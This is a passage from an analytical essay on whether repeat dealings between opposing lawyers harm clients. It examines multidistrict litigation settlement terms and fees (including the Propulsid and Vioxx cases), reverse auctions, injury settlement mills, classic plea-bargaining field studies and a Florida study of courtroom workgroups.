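The most direct evidence on repeat opponents comes from a variable that Uribe and colleagues included only as a control, the share of opposing lawyer pairs who had previously litigated against each other. The odds of a trial were about half as high when all the pairs had faced each other before as when none had, but the companies' share prices did 0.4 to 0.8 percentage points worse when the case ended. We would expect fewer trials and poorer results if lawyers were trading easy deals. However, the cases seem to have been no shorter, and may have been longer, which doesn't fit that explanation well. Companies that keep suing each other also tend to bring back the same lawyers. The estimates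 control for past lawsuits between the companies, but they may not capture how bitter or costly the disputes had become.

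## Settlements designed by lawyers who meet again and again

Court records show how quickly a case ended but seldom on what terms. Some mass lawsuits provide better evidence because their settlement agreements become public, so researchers can read what the lawyers on each side asked for. Many of these agreements come from multidistrict litigations (MDLs), whose lead lawyers often move on to the next MDL and face some of the same defence firms.

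### How an MDL works

Suppose a woman's artificial hip fails. She hires a local lawyer, who will take 40 per cent of whatever she recovers, and he sues the manufacturer in federal court. Thousands of other patients sue elsewhere. If the lawsuits share even one question of fact, a panel of federal judges can send them all to a single judge, who handles them until trial. Any lawsuit still unresolved by then should return to its original court. *Repeat Players in Multidistrict Litigation* (Burch and Williams, 2017) reports that by the end of 2013 the panel had centralised 462,501 lawsuits and sent back only 2.9 per cent of them.

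The judge appoints lead counsel to direct the case, a steering committee to make the main decisions, and liaison counsel to keep the other lawyers informed. In some MDLs the lawyers agree on a list of leaders and the judge approves it. In others anyone can apply, and some judges mix the two methods. Judges look for experience, a cooperative manner, and enough money to pay the costs until the case ends. In the litigation over the painkiller Vioxx, the leaders spent $41 million. Judges also ask each other about the applicants. One emailed his colleagues a list of names and asked whom he should avoid. The judge in the Hurricane Katrina litigation wrote that he looked above all for "team players". A lawyer who is combative in one MDL may therefore not be appointed in the next.

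The leaders earn fees from their own clients. They also collect a common-benefit fee out of each plaintiff's recovery for work that helps all the plaintiffs. If the woman with the failed hip gets $100,000 and the judge sets aside 6 per cent, her own lawyer's share falls from $40,000 to $34,000 and $6,000 goes into a fund for the leaders. She keeps $60,000. Some judges also take the leaders' expenses out of the plaintiff's share. In the litigation over the contraceptive NuvaRing, these expenses came to 4.5 per cent, which would be $4,500 on a $100,000 recovery. In the Vioxx litigation, the common-benefit fees alone reached $315 million.

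The woman didn't choose the lead lawyers and can't fire them, though they owe her a duty of loyalty. Her own lawyer has little say in the case. She can refuse a settlement, but if she does, her case stays with a judge who rarely sends cases back for trial, and some agreements require her lawyer to drop her as a client.

### Who leads the cases

Burch and Williams listed the lawyers whom judges had appointed to lead 73 multidistrict litigations (MDLs) about defective products and misleading sales, nearly all those pending in May 2013. The MDLs had begun over 22 years and contained about 312,500 lawsuits. On the plaintiffs' side, lawyers with more than one post held 767 of the 1,221 posts, or 62.8 per cent, and 50 lawyers held 30 per cent. Defendants hire their own lawyers, so judges appoint few of them, and lawyers with more than one post held only 17.6 per cent of the 414 defence posts. But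 a firm may assign different partners to different cases, and firms that appeared more than once held 82.3 per cent of those posts.

The plaintiffs' figure is inflated because one judge appointed the same 62 lawyers to lead four MDLs over pelvic mesh implants. If those four count as one, repeat players held 54.9 per cent of the plaintiffs' leadership posts.

Burch and Williams also drew a graph linking lawyers to the MDLs they had led. They used it to measure how many links each lawyer had, how often a lawyer lay on the shortest path between two others, and how well connected the lawyer's contacts were. All but two of the 73 MDLs belonged to a single network, and roughly the same few lawyers ranked highest on each measure. Richard Arsenault had led 18 MDLs, Christopher Seeger 16, Daniel Becnel and Dianne Nast 14 each, and Jerrold Parker 11.

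The graph records appointments, which may or may not go with friendship and favours. It also covers ties among plaintiffs' lawyers better than their ties to defence lawyers, which matter more for collusion between delegates. Some of those ties appear in the transcript of a 2013 hearing on who should lead a case about the price of lithium batteries. A plaintiffs' lawyer told the judge that his group "works collegially and cooperatively with every single person sitting at that defense table". When the judge asked whether the defence objected to the proposed leaders, a defence lawyer replied that he had known them for most of his 34 years in practice and had never had a problem with any of them. Acquaintance like this would be equally useful for the cooperation Gilson and Mnookin describe and the side deals Tirole describes.

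### What the lawyers wrote into the agreements

Burch and Williams obtained 13 private settlement agreements from ten of the 73 MDLs. Those ten MDLs contained 64,107 lawsuits, and at least one of the five best-connected lawyers had helped lead each MDL. Another 21 MDLs had settled on confidential terms. Burch and Williams searched the 13 agreements for terms that arguably serve the defendant or the lead lawyers more than the plaintiffs.

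| Term | Effect | How common |
|---|---|---|
| Walkaway | The defendant can cancel if too few plaintiffs accept | All 13 agreements |
| Recommendation | Lawyers must recommend the deal to clients, or use their best efforts to get them to accept | 11 agreements |
| Withdrawal | Lawyers must drop clients who refuse | 5 agreements |
| Negotiated fees | Lead lawyers settle some part of their own fees with the defendant | 8 of the 10 MDLs |
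| Latecomer reduction | People without a lawyer by a set date get less, typically by 29% | 3 agreements |
| Reversion | Some of the unspent money returns to the defendant | 4 agreements |

Merck could walk away from the settlement over its drug Vioxx if fewer than 85 per cent of plaintiffs accepted, and from the settlement over its bone drug Fosamax if even a single plaintiff refused.

These terms change the advice a lawyer has reason to give. Suppose a lawyer has 200 clients in an MDL and would earn $17,000 from the settlement for each. One client has unusually severe injuries and would do better to refuse. Normally, advising that client to refuse would put $17,000 of the lawyer's fees at risk. If the agreement covers only lawyers who recommend it to all their clients, the same advice could cost the lawyer $3.4 million.

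Negotiating fees with the defendant creates a different problem. Suppose a company is willing to pay $95 million to the plaintiffs and $5 million to the lead lawyers, but offers $80 million to the plaintiffs and $10 million to the lawyers instead. The company would save $10 million and the lawyers would gain $5 million, while the plaintiffs would lose $15 million. Tirole's inspector and worker might make the same kind of trade, but this one can happen in an agreement that a judge reads. A larger fee for the lead lawyers doesn't always cost the plaintiffs anything. In Vioxx it came out of the fees of the plaintiffs' individual lawyers.

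### Propulsid

The earliest of the 13 agreements concerned Johnson & Johnson's heartburn drug Propulsid, which plaintiffs blamed for injuries and deaths. Under a 2004 settlement, the company would pay only if 85 per cent of those with death claims and 75 per cent of those with injury claims enrolled. Clients who declined had to sign a form that let their lawyers withdraw. Those who enrolled gave up their lawsuits, and a panel of three doctors then decided who qualified for payment. A second settlement in 2005 covered people the first had not, and worked in much the same way.

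| | First settlement | Second settlement | Both |
|---|---|---|---|
| Claimants | 4,245 | 1,767 | 6,012 |
| Claimants paid | 32 | 5 | 37 |
| Total they received | $3.67 million | $2.85 million | $6.52 million |
| Average for those paid | $114,500 | $570,400 | $176,100 |
| Lead lawyers' fees | $22.5 million | $4.1 million | Over $27 million, including a small earlier fund |

The doctors turned down more than 99 per cent of the claimants. The leaders received about $4 for every $1 that went to claimants. Another 2,059 people enrolled in the second settlement but never submitted a claim form, and they also lost their right to sue.

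The lead lawyers had negotiated their main fees directly with Johnson & Johnson. For the first settlement, the court justified the fee by the roughly $87 million the company had deposited, not by what claimants received. Nobody objected. About $40 million of the deposit later went back to the company, and more than $16 million went to a Canadian settlement programme and to charity. The lead lawyers told the court they expected the agreement to become a template, and every later agreement in the sample shared some of its features.

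Two of the three tests, gain and coordination, are easy to meet here, since the two sides must coordinate in any settlement. Loss is harder to establish. Perhaps most of the claims were weak and would have failed at trial too, in which case a loyal lawyer could not have got much more. But if the claims were that weak, the leaders' work can't have benefited the claimants by anything like $27 million. The claimants also had to give up their lawsuits before they learned whether the doctors would accept their claims. Propulsid looks more like collusion than anything in the docket studies, but the evidence falls short of proof. The combined totals come from *Monopolies in Multidistrict Litigation* (Burch, 2017), in which Burch says she isn't trying to demonstrate explicit collusion but objects that nothing was in place to prevent it.

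### The case for experienced leaders

Bradt and Rave reply that critics of the lead lawyers give too little attention to the defendant. A drug company is also a repeat player, and it is the only possible buyer of a plaintiff's claim against it, since nobody else will pay her to drop it. Plaintiffs who bargain separately are in much the same position as workers in a town with one employer.

Plaintiffs acting together can offer a company an end to the litigation, which no lawyer acting alone can offer. Suppose a company faces 1,000 claims worth $50,000 each. It might pay $50 million to settle them one by one, and a further $10 million to be rid of them all, because uncertainty is hurting its share price. Bradt and Rave call the extra $10 million a peace premium, and it gives walkaway terms a legitimate purpose. If the company can cancel the settlement when too few plaintiffs accept, it can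 safely pay for complete peace.

Experienced lawyers can also afford to prepare a case for trial, which may cost $250,000 when the case depends on complicated science. Bradt and Rave cite research on several kinds of litigation in which specialists did better for their clients. In one study, malpractice specialists won settlements nearly twice as large as those other lawyers won in similar cases. This is good evidence that expertise helps, but weaker evidence about loyalty in MDLs, because an ordinary contingency lawyer earns more only when her client does, and a leader who negotiates a fee with the defendant doesn't have that incentive.

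Bradt and Rave also doubt that the leaders act as a cartel. In the litigation over Zimmer's hip implants, the firm with the most clients openly opposed a settlement that Seeger and another prominent lawyer had negotiated. But Bradt and Rave accept that leaders may settle for too little in return for high fees.

Even if a peace premium exists, it may not go to the plaintiffs. In the litigation over Biomet's hip implants, the manufacturer offered the lead lawyers $6 million if enough plaintiffs accepted the settlement. The judge said they could have the smaller of this sum and the 5 per cent common-benefit fee, which would have been about $7.2 million. They took the $6 million and pointed out that the plaintiffs and their lawyers would now get the 5 per cent back. Burch thinks this was less generous than it looked, because the lead lawyers apparently represented most of the plaintiffs themselves.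 Most of the $7.2 million would therefore have come out of their own fees, while the $6 million was extra money from the manufacturer.

### The missing comparison

Settling the argument would require evidence of what similar plaintiffs received when their lead lawyers were not repeat players, and both camps say this evidence doesn't exist. Most settlements are confidential, and even the public ones seldom disclose what individual plaintiffs were paid. The 13 agreements can't supply the comparison because at least one of the five best-connected lawyers helped lead each MDL that produced them.

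NuvaRing is the closest thing to a contrast. Repeat players held only 35 per cent of the plaintiffs' posts, the lowest share among the ten MDLs. Of the MDLs whose fee terms Burch and Williams could see, it was also the only one where the leaders had not negotiated any part of their fees with the defendant. But those leaders persuaded the judge to raise their fees from 5 to 11 per cent, and one case can't show much.

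A useful study would compare payments for similar injuries in MDLs and in state courts, or under lead lawyers who did and didn't know the defence lawyers. Judges tend to give the largest and hardest cases to the most experienced lawyers, so the comparison would be misleading unless it accounted for that. The results would be far more informative if judges sometimes chose lead lawyers at random from the qualified applicants.

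### Reverse auctions

Burch wants lawyers to compete harder for the lead, but competition to settle with the defendant can hurt plaintiffs badly. In a class action, one lawyer sues on behalf of everyone affected, and a court-approved settlement binds everyone who doesn't opt out. Suppose three lawyers bring rival class actions over the same overcharge, which cost customers $100 million. The first lawyer wants $60 million and the second wants $40 million. The third has little money and doesn't want to go to trial, so she will take $20 million with a $5 million fee for herself. If the company settles with her, the other two cases end and their lawyers earn nothing, so they have reason to lower their own demands before she signs.

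The legal scholar John Coffee called this a reverse auction, because the sellers bid the price down. In *Reynolds v. Beneficial National Bank* (2002), a case about tax-refund loans, a federal appeals court overturned a class settlement partly because the circumstances suggested a reverse auction. This kind of collusion doesn't require repeat play, since the company and the winning lawyer need not have met before or expect to meet again. An MDL should make a reverse auction harder, because the company faces a single set of lead lawyers, but the company can still look for a lawyer in the state courts who will settle for less.

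Burch and Williams describe two other forms of collusion that Coffee identified in class actions in 1995. In the older form, a defendant settles cheaply in exchange for high fees for the class's lawyers. In the newer one, a lawyer may make a side deal that pays his own clients more than the rest of the class.

### Injury firms with a going rate

Some lawyers settle thousands of small claims without any MDL. Nora Freeman Engstrom, a legal scholar, studied firms that do this in *Sunlight and Settlement Mills* (2011) and an earlier article. The firms advertise heavily, represent many people hurt in car accidents, and hardly ever sue. Clients may barely speak to a lawyer. The firms' negotiators deal constantly with the same insurance adjusters, and together they settle claims at customary rates that depend on a few facts, such as the type of injury and the treatment. Insurers get quick, predictable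 settlements, and the firms get fees for little work.

Clients with minor injuries or doubtful claims often did well, because they quickly received a going rate that was more than their claims might have earned on close examination. Those with serious injuries tended to be underpaid. Suppose the customary payment for a back injury is $10,000, which could be fair on average. Someone who recovers in a month may be delighted with it, while someone who can never work again may have given up ten times as much.

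Engstrom relied largely on interviews and legal records, which are good evidence of how the firms operate but weaker evidence of what particular clients would have won elsewhere. In multidistrict litigation, too, the plaintiffs with the most valuable claims have the most to lose from a deal that lumps everyone together.

### Consent, judges and the new federal rule

American professional rules forbid a lawyer to settle several clients' claims together unless each client gives informed consent in writing. The lawyer must first explain what claims the settlement covers and what each person will get. How well this protects clients depends on the advice they receive, and a lawyer who stands to lose her fee on 200 cases is poorly placed to advise a single client. In Propulsid, people who consented to the procedure could not know how few of them would be paid.

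The Vioxx agreement at first required lawyers to recommend it to every client. After some lawyers objected that this was unethical, the parties reinterpreted the requirement as applying only when this was in the client's interest. Most later agreements in the sample asked only for "best efforts", though Burch and Williams can only presume that the criticism was the reason.

Class actions have a stronger safeguard, because a judge must find that the settlement is fair, reasonable and adequate, and class members can object and appeal. The original class settlement over Sulzer's hip implants gave participants a claim on nearly all the company's assets. Anyone who opted out would have had to wait at least six years for payment. Objectors appealed, and the lawyers improved the benefits and dropped the claim on the assets before the court ruled.

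Private MDL settlements don't need this approval. The judge controls common-benefit fees, but that power has worked best when someone complained. In the Vioxx litigation, the leaders used the settlement to raise their fee from the 3 per cent the judge had set to 8 per cent. Other lawyers objected, and the judge eventually allowed 6.5 per cent. In the litigation over the contraceptives Yasmin and Yaz, nobody objected, and the leaders' fee rose from 4 to 9 per cent.

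Lead lawyers can also get around a judge's refusal. The judge in the Zimmer litigation twice refused to make plaintiffs in state courts pay the leaders, partly because the leaders had done nothing for those plaintiffs. The leaders then wrote a 4 per cent charge on every settling plaintiff into the settlement agreement. Because such a charge takes part of the proceeds, it gives lawyers in state courts less reason to try for a better result, and they are among the few who could show that one was possible.

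A new federal rule for MDLs, Rule 16.1, took effect in December 2025. It encourages judges to hold an early conference on how to run the case, including how to choose the lead lawyers, whether to review their appointments and how to pay them. It doesn't require a judge to approve private settlements, so it would not have stopped the one in Propulsid. A year is too short to judge the rule's effect on payments, since even the fastest of the ten MDLs that Burch and Williams examined took nearly 15 months to reach its first settlement.

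Burch has proposed going further, by paying the leaders a share of what claimants actually receive and asking for the cases of plaintiffs who refuse a settlement to go back to their home courts. At the 6 per cent rate that the Propulsid court initially set, the leaders there would have earned about $390,000 on the money paid to claimants. Sending cases home would give plaintiffs a real alternative to a bad offer. It could also make complete peace harder to deliver, and Bradt and Rave warn against reforms that reduce what defendants will pay for it.

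## What observers saw in criminal courts

Researchers can sometimes read the written agreement from a mass settlement, but when a prosecutor and a defence lawyer settle a burglary charge in a courthouse corridor, the file records little more than a plea and a sentence. Most of what we know about how lawyers reach these deals comes from people who watched them negotiate or asked them about it.

Five studies from the 1960s and 1970s still shape the subject. Sudnow's *Normal crimes* (1965) describes a public defender's office in California, whose salaried lawyers represented people too poor to hire their own. Blumberg's *The Practice of Law as Confidence Game* (1967) draws on his years as a lawyer in the criminal courts of one large city, and he did not claim that his method was rigorous. Alschuler's *The Defense Attorney's Role in Plea Bargaining* (1975) reports conversations with prosecutors,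 defence lawyers and judges in ten big cities in 1967–68, and he called his work a kind of legal journalism. Eisenstein and Jacob's *Felony Justice* (1977) combines observation and interviews with the records of 4,500 felony defendants in Baltimore, Chicago and Detroit. For *Adapting to Plea Bargaining*, which became a book in 1978, Heumann tried to interview every prosecutor and public defender in six Connecticut courts to learn why newcomers end up bargaining most of their cases.

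The observers all found opposing lawyers cooperating far more than their official roles suggest. They disagreed about why, and only some of their explanations involve collusion.

### The usual price of a usual crime

The lawyers Sudnow watched shared a picture of how each kind of crime typically happens. In a "normal" burglary, the burglar carried no weapon, did little damage and took things of small value. If a burglary fitted this picture, the defender and the prosecutor reduced the charge to petty theft with hardly any discussion. The lesser charge had to carry a sentence both lawyers thought the defendant deserved, even if it didn't describe what he had done. A man accused of molesting a child might plead guilty to loitering around a schoolyard when there was no schoolyard nearby. The defender assumed that his client was guilty and questioned him mainly to find out whether the crime was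 a normal one.

In *Bargaining for Justice*, Buckle and Buckle (1974) saw something similar when they followed cases through the Massachusetts district courts. The type of crime influenced each bargain more than anything else.

A going rate saves everyone time and gives an ordinary defendant a discount that his lawyer doesn't have to fight for. It works badly for a defendant whose case is stronger than it looks, because nobody asks the questions that would reveal its strength. People with severe injuries fared badly at the settlement mills for much the same reason.

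### Clients who don't know the price

Alschuler describes a lawyer in Austin, Texas, who had four secretaries and often met his clients for the first time in court, where they could recognise him by his red tie and red socks. A client on a first drunk-driving charge arrived at the courthouse and found that the lawyer wasn't coming until the afternoon. The client had to go to work, so a secretary told him over the phone to plead guilty and pay the fine. The lawyer, whom he never met or spoke to, charged him $250. He got the same sentence as almost everyone else who pleaded guilty to that charge there, with or without a lawyer, so he could have saved the fee if he had known there was a standard sentence.

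Blumberg thought that many defence lawyers made their living from this kind of ignorance. They kept their clients anxious, hinted at friends in the prosecutor's office, and presented an ordinary plea as something those friends had made possible. A judge might help by postponing a jailed client's case so that the lawyer could collect his fee, which he doubted he would get once the case was over. Judges also sat, looking almost bored, through passionate speeches that lawyers made to impress their clients, and the opposing lawyers chatted amiably afterwards.

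A man who spends extra weeks in jail so that his lawyer can collect a fee is harmed by the delay, and the lawyer couldn't have arranged it alone. This is the closest thing to open collusion in the five studies, although the judge represents neither side and Blumberg didn't count how often it happened.

Other lawyers failed their clients without colluding with anyone. A lawyer who collects a flat $500 in advance, for example, earns $250 an hour if a guilty plea takes him two hours, but $12.50 an hour if a trial takes 40. Alschuler heard of a Los Angeles lawyer who charged $200 and sometimes entered 25 guilty pleas in a day. His informants disagreed about how many defence lawyers pleaded nearly everyone guilty. Estimates ranged from a tenth or less to over half, but even the informants who gave the lowest estimates usually added that these lawyers probably handled most of the cases in which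 defendants paid for a lawyer.

Such lawyers probably got worse deals too, since a prosecutor has little reason to make concessions for a plea he will get regardless. A former California prosecutor remembered always refusing one lawyer who used to phone and ask him to drop a client's earlier convictions from the case, adding that the client would plead guilty anyway.

Fees can't be the whole explanation, because public defenders earn a salary and pleaded their clients guilty about as often. In New York City in 1970, guilty pleas accounted for 96 per cent of convictions among clients of the Legal Aid Society, which defended the poor, and 96 per cent of all felony convictions. In Santa Clara County, California, 11 per cent of felony cases went to trial before the county set up a defender's office. The office tried only 6 per cent of its own, which its head cited as an achievement. These figures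 suggest that something besides the fee leads lawyers to settle. They don't show that public defenders served their clients badly, because those clients are poorer and more likely to have criminal records.

### Clearing the docket together

Eisenstein and Jacob treated the judge, prosecutor and defence lawyer who work together as a small organisation, which they called a courtroom workgroup. In their account, its members want to do justice, dispose of their cases, stay on good terms and avoid surprises. A guilty plea helps with the last three, and if the defendant is guilty, the members can believe it also does justice.

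Many observers explained plea bargaining mainly by the number of cases. Alschuler had written in 1968 that concessions to defendants who pleaded guilty grew almost in step with the need to avoid trials. Heumann doubted this. In *A Note on Plea Bargaining and Case Pressure* he compared Connecticut courts over many decades, starting in the 1880s, and found that those with few cases held trials about as rarely as those with many. Critics took him to mean that caseload didn't matter at all. He answered in an *Author's Reply* that he had questioned only a direct relationship, and that caseloads above some level may well change how lawyers bargain. Buckle and Buckle also concluded that bargaining was not a response to crowded dockets. They thought courts needed it to reconcile conflicting goals, and that the people involved felt bound by their own norms to give the defendant a kind of bargained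 due process.

The more guilty pleas heavy caseloads can explain, the less reason to suspect collusion. If lawyers with time to spare plead just as many clients guilty, then either most of those clients have nothing to gain from a trial or the lawyers have some other reason to avoid one.

### How newcomers learn, and what happens to those who don't

Heumann's interviews support the view that most clients have little to gain from a trial. New defenders arrived expecting to fight cases and discovered that most of their clients were guilty, had no serious legal argument, and could expect a heavier sentence after a trial. They also found that routine motions annoyed prosecutors and judges and seldom achieved much. Heumann insisted that newcomers mostly learned this from the cases and didn't need to be taught it. He warned that it was easy but misleading to imagine that veterans conspired to force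 them into line.

Lawyers who broke the norms did face consequences in some places. One public defender in Denver displeased all the judges, partly because he took as many as 20 per cent of his cases to trial. Prosecutors could also withhold information, which the law at the time often didn't oblige them to share. A Houston prosecutor said he opened his files to defence lawyers who wanted to check whether a client was lying. "If they are looking for a loophole, they don't see it," he added. A Philadelphia prosecutor refused to show police reports to lawyers who might make too much of small discrepancies in court.

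This punishment falls on the lawyer's other clients. If a defender embarrasses a prosecutor with a police report on Monday, the prosecutor may refuse to show her another client's file on Tuesday. Protecting her other clients is a respectable reason to hold back on Monday, but doing so harms Monday's client.

Some lawyers found that toughness worked better. A few refused to discuss any plea until they had seen the file, and prosecutors gave way once they realised this wasn't a bluff. The Houston defence lawyer Richard Haynes told Alschuler that lawyers whom prosecutors feared could charge more and won better deals for their clients. But after Haynes won 183 drunk-driving cases in a row, prosecutors stopped offering him deals, because each wanted to be the one who beat him.

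Knowing a prosecutor well can even help a defender interpret his refusal to share a file. If a prosecutor who always shares his files keeps one closed, a public defender with half a dozen cases that afternoon can guess that the evidence is weak. A private lawyer who appears once a month can't be sure, because the prosecutor may just be annoyed with him.

### Favours between lawyers

Critics most often accused public defenders of sacrificing some clients to help others. Alschuler looked for express agreements of this kind and saw no evidence of them "even in isolated instances". He did hear of express trades by private lawyers who represented several people accused of the same crime, usually because the prosecutor wanted a severe sentence for the suspected ringleader. In one federal case, a lawyer arranged a deal for five clients in which two pleaded guilty to felonies, one pleaded to a lesser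 offence and two went free. When one of the clients, Truglio, hesitated, the lawyer warned him that all five would go to prison if he refused. An appeals court ruled that the lawyer had a conflict of interest and that Truglio should have been allowed to withdraw his plea. Public defenders rarely face this temptation, because courts readily appoint separate lawyers for poor defendants charged together.

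Alschuler's evidence about public defenders was vaguer. He heard them remind prosecutors of past favours, with remarks such as "I went along with you in that burglary case last week". Private lawyers did the same, and he couldn't tell whether these reminders affected the result. He also cites a survey in San Bernardino County, California, in which six of nine public defenders agreed that they should contest only major points in order to strengthen their relationship with prosecutors over a series of cases.

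Suppose a defender has two clients facing the same prosecutor. One is a man with a long record whose car the police searched on weak grounds. If she challenges the search, the prosecutor will offer eight months to avoid a hearing. The other is a 19-year-old whom the police caught inside a shop, and the best she can get for him on the merits is ten months. The prosecutor wants to look firm with repeat offenders and cares little about the 19-year-old. The defender drops the challenge, the first man pleads guilty and gets 13 months, and the 19-year-old gets four.

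| | Each case on its merits | After the trade | Difference |
|---|---|---|---|
| Man with a record | 8 months | 13 months | 5 more |
| 19-year-old | 10 months | 4 months | 6 fewer |
| Total | 18 months | 17 months | 1 fewer |

Her clients will spend a month less in prison between them, so the defender can tell herself that she has done some good. But the first man will serve five months that a loyal lawyer would have spared him, and he has no way of finding out. By coordinating, both lawyers have avoided a hearing. If this defender made many such trades, her clients' average sentence would be slightly shorter than that of clients whose lawyers never traded. The harm would show up only as a wider gap between the sentences of the clients she favoured and those of the clients she didn't.

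A defense lawyer and a prosecutor needn't agree on a trade aloud. The defense lawyer could leave a challenge unfiled in one client's case, then ask for leniency in another client's case a few days later. The American Bar Association's standards forbid lawyers to seek concessions for one client through an agreement that harms another, but they are hard to apply when the agreement is unspoken.

The defender in the example favours the client she feels sorry for. Other lawyers had different reasons for favouring some clients. A Texas lawyer told an interviewer that if a prosecutor owed him a favour, he would save it for a client who paid well and not waste it on a poor defendant the court had assigned him. A Legal Aid lawyer in New York told a reporter that he did his best for clients he considered good people and secretly asked the prosecutor to raise bail for the others.

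Alschuler also gives an example in which trust between opponents helped defendants. When Earl Warren, later Chief Justice of the United States, was district attorney of Alameda County, California, he made an arrangement with the county's first public defender, Willard Shea. If Shea sincerely believed that a client was innocent, Warren would show him the whole file, and if Shea still believed it after reading the file, Warren would ask the judge to dismiss the case. Shea came to him five or six times a year and changed his mind more than half the time. In the remaining cases, two or three a year, the defendant went free. The arrangement lasted seven or eight years.

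Alschuler thought such arrangements hurt a defender's other clients. A defender who vouches for one client in a hundred makes less effort for the other 99, and the prosecutor can draw conclusions from his silence about them. Alschuler called this an implicit trade-out and suspected it governed most bargaining between prosecutors and public defenders. He may be right, but Shea's other clients were worse off only if Shea would otherwise have fought harder for them, and Warren remembered him as a vigorous opponent.

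A heavy caseload also limits how often a defence lawyer can ask for favours. A private lawyer in Chicago pointed out that he had perhaps six cases a year with any one prosecutor and could ask for a break in every one. A public defender with 15 cases a day can't do that, however friendly they are with the prosecutor.

The same conflict can arise in any kind of law. Condlin (1992), in *Bargaining in the Dark*, argues that lawyers often can't both preserve their bargaining relationships, as practical advice recommends, and get as much as they can for the present client, as professional ethics requires.

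### What defenders say about their own bargaining

*The Shadow Bargainers* reports a much larger and more recent survey, sent to 2,265 public defenders in 31 offices across 13 states. The 579 who answered rated how important 24 factors were to the outcome of a negotiation, from 1 (not important at all) to 5 (extremely important). They rated their relationship with the prosecutor as relatively unimportant and their own caseload as the least important factor, at 1.87 among those who handled felonies.

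Fifteen interviews the researchers held before the survey gave a different impression. One defender said, "I know I get deals from DAs that other lawyers don't", and put it down to trust. Another expected better offers from some prosecutors and very bad ones from others, depending on how well they got along. The interviews and the survey answers may both be honest. A defender who deals with the same few prosecutors every week has little to compare them with, so she may not notice how the relationship helps or harms her clients. The researchers treat the low rating for caseload as wishful thinking. They also point out that only about a quarter of the defenders replied, probably the more conscientious ones.

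The answers about what defenders do are more revealing than the ratings. Prosecutors usually made the first concrete offer, and defenders generally thought it somewhat unfavourable. When defenders made the first offer, close to half described it as unfavourable to their own client, and only 15 per cent described it as extremely favourable. Nearly a quarter said their clients seldom or never got a heavier sentence for going to trial. Those defenders risked little by asking for more, yet their opening offers were on average only reasonable.

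We would expect people to bargain this way if both sides knew the going rate and saw no point in starting far from it, but busy people who haven't prepared also bargain this way. Defenders with mostly minor cases estimated that they spent 20 minutes on each negotiation and 17 minutes advising the client about it, and the researchers suspect these estimates are too high.

Other observers have seen more conflict between defence and prosecution. *Trial by Plea Bargain* (1996), based on fieldwork among court-appointed defence lawyers, describes lawyers who negotiated many times for a single client, in a process that sometimes resembled a trial. Cooperation can also stop when the stakes are high. The head of the public defender's office in Oakland told Alschuler that prosecutors there shared whatever the law allowed, except in homicide cases, where he needed a court order like everyone else.

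### A quick plea can be good advice

Suppose a prosecutor offers 12 months and the sentence after a conviction at trial would be 24. If the chance of conviction is 95 per cent, the expected sentence at trial is 22.8 months, and a loyal lawyer would recommend the plea. If the chance is 40 per cent, the expected sentence is 9.6 months, and she would advise the client to refuse unless he badly wanted to avoid the risk. An observer in the corridor sees the same three-minute conversation either way. To tell the two cases apart, the observer would have to judge the evidence, and there may be little of it if the lawyers never investigated.

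The field studies are strong evidence of what lawyers believe and of what they expect from one another. Court files would not show, for example, that a prosecutor closes his records to lawyers who look for loopholes. Most of what Alschuler reports is hearsay, as he admits. He gave it more weight when prosecutors and defence lawyers in different cities told him the same thing. That is a sensible test of whether a practice exists, but weak evidence of how common it is.

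None of the observers could compare how the same defender worked with familiar prosecutors and with strangers, because nearly all the lawyers they watched knew each other. The closest available comparison is between public defenders, who see the same prosecutors daily, and private lawyers, who usually don't. If familiarity did serious harm, public defenders' clients should do worse. According to Alschuler, studies that controlled for the charge, bail and criminal record mostly found only minor differences in sentences. This counts somewhat against the most pessimistic accounts, but private lawyers include both the best trial lawyers and those who plead every client guilty, so their average result is a poor measure of loyalty. Researchers have since used case records to measure familiarity itself.

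Alschuler concluded that only abolishing plea bargaining would solve the problems he described. *In Defense of Bargain Justice* accepts that the practice is open to abuse but disputes that it is beyond repair. Heumann later returned to the subject with Kavin and Chugh in *Courtroom Workgroups* (2021), for which they interviewed 12 people who work in state and federal courts. They warn against crediting workgroups with outcomes that have other causes, and suggest studying cities that have recently elected unusually progressive prosecutors, where the prosecutors change but the defenders and judges stay largely the same.

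## What case records say about familiar prosecutors and defenders

Case files name the judge and lawyers in each case, so a researcher can count how often they had met, which the courthouse observers did not do. Metcalfe (2016) did this for a large Florida county in *The Role of Courtroom Workgroups in Felony Case Dispositions*. Defenders who had met the prosecutor before went to trial more often, although the field studies had led Metcalfe to expect more pleas and faster cases among people who knew each other.

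### Counting past meetings

Metcalfe used public defenders' files on felony cases that began between 2002 and 2010. Because trials were so rare, the sample includes 408 trials, nearly all of them, and 497 randomly chosen cases that ended in a plea. For each case, Metcalfe counted the earlier cases in the sample that the same prosecutor and defender had handled together, and did the same for the prosecutor and judge and for all three people. The table shows results for a simpler measure, which recorded only whether they had met before.

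| Who had met before | Odds of a plea | Time to finish the case |
|---|---|---|
| Judge, prosecutor and defender | 36% lower | No clear difference |
| Prosecutor and defender | 55% lower | About 9% shorter |
| Prosecutor and judge | 56% higher | No clear difference |

The odds of a plea are the number of pleas per trial. If lawyers who had never met tried one case in 100, a 55 per cent fall in the odds would mean lawyers who had met tried about 2.2 in 100, so nearly every case would still end in a plea. According to the paper's abstract, cases also finished sooner when the prosecutor and judge knew each other, but none of the paper's estimates for that pair differs clearly from zero.

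The results for similarity were closer to what Metcalfe expected. When all three people were the same sex, the odds of a plea were 72 per cent higher and cases finished about 21 per cent sooner. Large gaps in experience made a plea less likely, while sharing a race or a law school made no clear difference. In the Pennsylvania civil cases, however, Johnston and Waldfogel found that opponents who had been classmates were more likely to go to trial.

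Metcalfe suggests that a defender who is new to a prosecutor may go along with him to earn goodwill, while one who knows him well feels free to refuse. Lawyers who have known each other for a long time can also have long-running conflicts. The prosecutor Metcalfe interviewed called public defenders "kind of a pain", and the defender described prosecutors who would suddenly withdraw every offer and set the case for trial.

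Metcalfe's sampling may have produced much of the result. The sample holds nearly every trial but only about one in 65 of the other cases. A prosecutor and defender who settled 130 cases together would appear about twice, as would a pair who tried two cases and settled only a few. Pairs who often went to trial therefore look more familiar than they were, and pairs who usually settled look less familiar. Metcalfe acknowledged that the sampling affected the familiarity measures and repeated the analysis with weights that restored the true mix of pleas and trials, but weights can't restore the past meetings that the sample left out.

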